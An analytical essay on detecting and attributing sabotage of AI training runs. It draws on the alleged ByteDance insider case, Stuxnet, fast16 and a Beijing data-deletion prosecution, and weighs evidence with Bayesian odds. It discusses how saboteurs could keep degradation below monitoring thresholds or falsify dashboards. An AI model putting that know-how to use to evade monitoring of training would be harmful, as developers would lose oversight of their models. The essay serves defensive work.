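The most serious allegations are anonymous, and no named source has confirmed them. *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, which urges the research community to reconsider a prize given to one of Tian's papers, alleges that he interfered with at least two projects over five months. It also alleges that he attended the team's debugging meetings and adapted to what he heard. According to Rogelberg, other posts described him as "pretending to be clueless" in meetings about the damage.

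No one has publicly explained how ByteDance identified him, either. The anonymous report mentions "clear evidence" without describing it. No account attributes his identification to a loss curve, a gradient norm or any other training monitor. That is only weak evidence that monitoring played no part, since companies seldom publish their internal investigations.

If the anonymous report is accurate, though, the problem was easier to detect than to attribute. The report describes large experiments that stalled or failed and results that nobody could reproduce, which are much more conspicuous than slow degradation. Tian's colleagues knew that something was wrong, but they doubted their own findings and looked for the cause in their own work.

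If the interference began in June, as ByteDance's notice implies, the company dismissed Tian one to three months later. If it lasted five months and ended in July, the dismissal came about half a year after it began. Both figures include the time ByteDance took to notice the problem, explain it, identify a person and decide what to do about him.

### Stuxnet and the failing centrifuges

Stuxnet is the best-documented case of industrial sabotage made to look like equipment failure. The United States and Israel created the malware to slow Iran's uranium enrichment. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* recounts that a Dutch mole installed it in Iran in the autumn of 2007. Stuxnet raised the pressure inside centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium gas, and made them spin out of control. Meanwhile, it sent the operators false readings that looked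 normal.

Stuxnet's makers wanted to damage Iran's centrifuges gradually, without engineers finding the cause. They hoped this would slow the nuclear programme and bring Iran back to negotiations. Covert degradation of an AI run would have much the same purpose.

Stuxnet went undetected for about three years. It was discovered because it spread to computers outside Natanz, the enrichment site, and made them crash, not because of the centrifuge failures. Had it stayed inside the plant, it might have remained undetected for much longer.

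Its discovery also harmed the programme by making Iranian engineers lose confidence in their equipment and suspect sabotage whenever something went wrong. A team that has been attacked once may therefore recognise the next attack sooner, but it will also spend time investigating ordinary faults as possible attacks.

### fast16 and the wrong simulations

In April 2026, the security company SentinelOne described fast16, malware from about 2005 that altered the results of high-precision calculations. According to The Hacker News (2026), its researchers concluded that the malware copied itself between computers to produce "equivalent inaccurate calculations across an entire facility". Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis of the code, supports the finding that fast16 tampered with physics simulations.

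Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed this with its own analysis and identified two of the targeted programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. The malware altered results only when a simulation matched the design of a nuclear weapon. The physicist David Albright told Zero Day that Iran is the most likely target, but he could not exclude other countries.

In several versions, the false values diverged gradually from the true ones, so a graph would show no sudden break. Albright thinks that engineers would not have found a reduction of 1% to 5% unusual. Symantec is less certain that the changes were inconspicuous, because the malware altered individual outputs without adjusting everything that depended on them, and an expert might have noticed the inconsistencies.

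Nobody knows how the engineers reacted, but from the order of the malware's code, the attackers seem to have added support for an old version of the simulation software after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers blamed the software and went back to the earlier version, and that the attackers then adapted the malware to it. This assumes that the attackers wrote the code in the order it appears.

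If the suggestion is right, the engineers ran a sensible test and it misled them. ByteDance's automated search for faults also includes undoing a recent software change. Moving to another computer would not have helped either. The malware had spread across the network, so a second computer that seemed to provide an independent check would have had the same fault.

The malware did not install itself on computers that ran any of 18 security products, so a protected computer would have given correct results, and comparing them with results from other computers could have exposed the tampering. But the engineers would have needed a reason to make that comparison, and Zero Day quotes Vikram Thakur of Symantec as saying that people in 2005 still mostly trusted computers.

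It is unclear whether the victims ever found fast16. The first known public trace was a mention in a US National Security Agency tool leaked in 2017, 12 years after the date stamped in the code. The first public explanation came nine years later. Attribution to the United States, Israel or an ally is still an inference from that leak and the choice of target.

### How these cases differ from AI training

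Both programs falsified what engineers saw. Someone who falsified the loss on a training dashboard could still be caught, because the team can test the saved weights on a separate system. The engineers running the centrifuges that Stuxnet attacked could not copy a centrifuge and test it elsewhere. But a model that is 3% worse than it should be is harder to notice than a broken centrifuge, because it looks like any other model.

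The fast16 case is closer to AI training because the engineers didn't know the right answer in advance. But they could repeat a simulation on a clean computer and expect nearly the same numbers. A frontier run is too expensive to repeat in full, and ordinary training software gives slightly different results each time.

Frontier training code also changes far more often than the simulation software that fast16 targeted. Its makers adapted fast16 to as many as ten versions of that software over a period of years, perhaps with help from continuing intelligence on what the engineers were using. Malware that an outsider had fitted to an AI developer's training code would soon stop working or start causing visible errors. An insider could keep up with the changes more easily. Frequent changes also make an unauthorised alteration harder to pick out.

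Stuxnet had about three years at a plant that kept operating, whereas a training run usually ends after weeks or months. A saboteur has to do enough harm in that time, and the team has to notice the harm before the time is up to save the run.

### Why attribution lags behind diagnosis

Diagnosis tells a team what went wrong but not whether anyone intended it. Bayes' rule shows how much extra evidence the team needs to settle that:

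odds of sabotage after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if sabotage) / P(evidence if accident)

The fraction on the right, called the likelihood ratio, measures how much better sabotage explains the evidence than an accident does. Nobody knows what share of anomalies are sabotage, but suppose for illustration that it is one in 1,000. The odds of sabotage before any evidence are then 1 to 999.

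If the odds of sabotage start at 1 to 999, evidence that is ten times more likely under sabotage than under an accident raises them to 10 to 999, a probability of about 1%. Evidence that is 1,000 times more likely raises the probability to about 50%. To be 95% sure, the team would need evidence that is about 19,000 times more likely.

When sabotage is rare, even a warning sign that is ten times as common in sabotage as in accidents will mostly flag accidents. Suppose the sign appears in 80% of sabotage cases and 8% of accidents, and one in 1,000 anomalies is sabotage. Among 1,000 anomalies, the team would see the sign in about 80 accidents and probably in the one real case. If it treated every flagged anomaly as an attack, it would be wrong about 80 times and right at most once.

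A loss curve is seldom even ten times as likely under sabotage as under accident. The same wrong setting produces the same curve whether someone mistyped it or chose it deliberately, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A saboteur might prefer faults that stay just below an alarm threshold, so a quiet, lasting loss of quality would be somewhat more suspicious than a crash. But many accidental bugs are just as quiet, including several that Amazon found in new training software. Better loss monitoring would therefore speed up detection and perhaps diagnosis, but would have little direct effect on attribution.

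### Evidence that separates malice from accident

A criminal case in Beijing shows how investigators can establish intent when the technical facts are already clear. According to 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), an engineer logged in to a server cluster that his department had stopped using and deleted another team's files. Maintenance staff noticed after 17 hours, by which time he had deleted 89 terabytes, including training material and models. The AI training system stopped working.

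The engineer said he had thought the files were no longer needed. Prosecutors found that he had earlier agreed to let an outside contact use the company's computing power without permission. More than a month after the deletion, he wrote to that contact that he would dare to do it again. Prosecutors concluded that he had deleted the files to make room for the contact's model. Eighteen months after the deletion, the court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and an appeal failed.

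This incident was very different from slow degradation, and the engineer had used his own account. The dispute was over his intent, and the messages did much to settle it. He was apparently trying to obtain computing resources, not to harm a model, and Tian said much the same about his own aim. Neither case is much of a guide to what a foreign intelligence service would do.

In an AI training run, the most useful evidence is likely to come from records of who did what. Access logs show which accounts opened or changed files. Signed code changes carry a cryptographic mark that ties each change to an account and reveals later alterations. Data provenance records show where training data came from and who processed it. The table lists what each could reveal and the innocent explanations a team would have to rule out.

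| Evidence | What would suggest sabotage | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | An account changed files that its owner had no reason to touch | A shared account or an automated job |
| Signed code changes | The running code differs from the code that reviewers approved | An urgent fix that nobody recorded |
| Data provenance | Harmful data entered after the filters, with no approved source | A fault in the data pipeline |
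| Recurrence after a fix | The damage returns in a different form once engineers remove the cause | An incomplete fix or a second bug |
| Messages and other conduct | Someone discussed the damage beforehand or lied about it later | A careless joke, or fear of blame for a mistake |

Several moderately strong pieces of evidence can together make sabotage probable even when none does so alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a recurring fault is 10 times as likely with sabotage as without it, an unapproved code change 50 times, and an unexplained login 20 times. If the three are independent, the combined ratio is 10 × 50 × 20 = 10,000, which raises the probability of sabotage from 0.1% to about 91%. But if one hurried engineer logged in at night, changed the code without approval and failed to fix the bug properly, a single innocent explanation accounts for all three, and multiplying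 the ratios would greatly overstate the case for sabotage.

Showing that someone acted deliberately doesn't show who it was. If an attacker uses stolen credentials, the logs will contain the owner's name. According to the anonymous report on ByteDance, Tian accused colleagues of framing him. A company can answer such a claim only if its records link actions to people, not just to accounts.

Symantec advises organisations worried about malware like fast16 to regularly list the drivers (low-level software) on every computer, investigate anything unsigned or unfamiliar, and block programs that nobody has approved. These checks can reveal an intruder even when the team can't tell that its calculations are wrong. In that case, investigators can start on attribution before anyone has detected the damage.

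### What shortens or lengthens the delay

A credible warning helps because it raises the starting odds of sabotage. If intelligence leads a team to think that one anomaly in 20 is sabotage, evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten raises the probability to about 34%, compared with 1% without the warning. A ratio of 1,000 raises it to 98%. This complicates the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because a state that openly threatens to sabotage rival AI projects gives them such a warning and makes its own covert options harder to use.

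If a warning is wrong and sabotage still causes one in 1,000 incidents, the team will mistake many accidents for attacks and may accuse innocent people.

A saboteur may also alter or delete the evidence, which tamper-evident records help to expose. In one common design, each log entry includes a hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. The team also has to keep a copy where the people running the training can't rewrite it. People tend to investigate slow degradation late, and without such records, an investigation months later may have little evidence to use.

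Limiting access narrows the list of suspects. If 200 people could have made a change, each starts with an average 0.5% probability of being responsible, even after the team has proved sabotage. With five people, the average is 20%. Lv reports that an industry insider told Yicai the ByteDance incident showed a lack of this kind of access separation. The same person said real-time monitoring can detect abuse of permissions but requires considerable investment and coordination between departments. Nobody has shown publicly that such monitoring would have caught Tian sooner.

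Including security staff in incident reviews could also shorten the delay. Engineers tend to look for what broke, so security staff could check who had touched the affected system, and do so quietly before everyone in the meeting knows what the team suspects. The allegation that Tian attended debugging meetings is unverified, but the weakness is real, because the people with the access to sabotage a run are often those the team invites to help repair it.

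The number of legitimate changes makes sabotage harder to trace. ByteDance counted 9,582 manual restarts in three months, or more than 100 a day across the company. Even if the records show who made every change, somebody has to judge which ones made sense. When the degradation is slow, the search may cover weeks of changes because the team doesn't know exactly when the damage began.

AI-written code makes that judgement harder. A signature can show which account submitted the code, but the person behind the account may not have written it or read it closely. Reviewers would once have asked the author to explain an odd line, but now it can be an ordinary mistake by a coding assistant. Keeping people's instructions to the assistant would help, because a request for a harmful change is much better evidence of intent than the change itself.

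People are also reluctant to suspect colleagues, usually with good reason, because nearly all faults are accidents and a team works badly when everyone is under suspicion. This reluctance does the most harm when a fault keeps coming back. A rule that automatically sends certain cases to security could start an investigation without any engineer having to accuse someone. It could cover, for instance, any fault that returns after a confirmed fix or any running code that doesn't match the approved version.

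### How long attribution might take

The known cases support only a rough estimate. An insider who keeps interfering at a company with ordinary logs and no prior warning might go unidentified for one to six months. That range covers the different accounts of the ByteDance case, where the alleged symptoms were conspicuous. Identifying someone who degrades a run slowly could easily take longer, because the team first has to notice the degradation. BLOOM's engineers needed two weeks to notice and explain a fault that nobody was trying to hide.

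Once the team knows the technical cause, identifying who was responsible might take days or weeks if the records are reliable and security staff are involved early. This depends largely on whether the cause is a specific change that the records can trace. If the team knows only that the final loss is slightly too high, it has no particular file or login to investigate.

A capable outside attacker who interferes briefly and then stops could remain unidentified for years or permanently. Stuxnet went unidentified for three years and fast16 for much longer, which makes this plausible, although both had advantages that someone attacking a modern AI developer might lack. These judgements rest on a handful of cases, and as with accidents, the known cases probably understate how long identification takes.

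Many training runs last only one to four months, so a team would often identify a saboteur only after the run had finished, if at all. The team could still rescue the model without identifying the saboteur, by fixing the fault and returning to a good checkpoint, but the saboteur would keep the same access for the next run.
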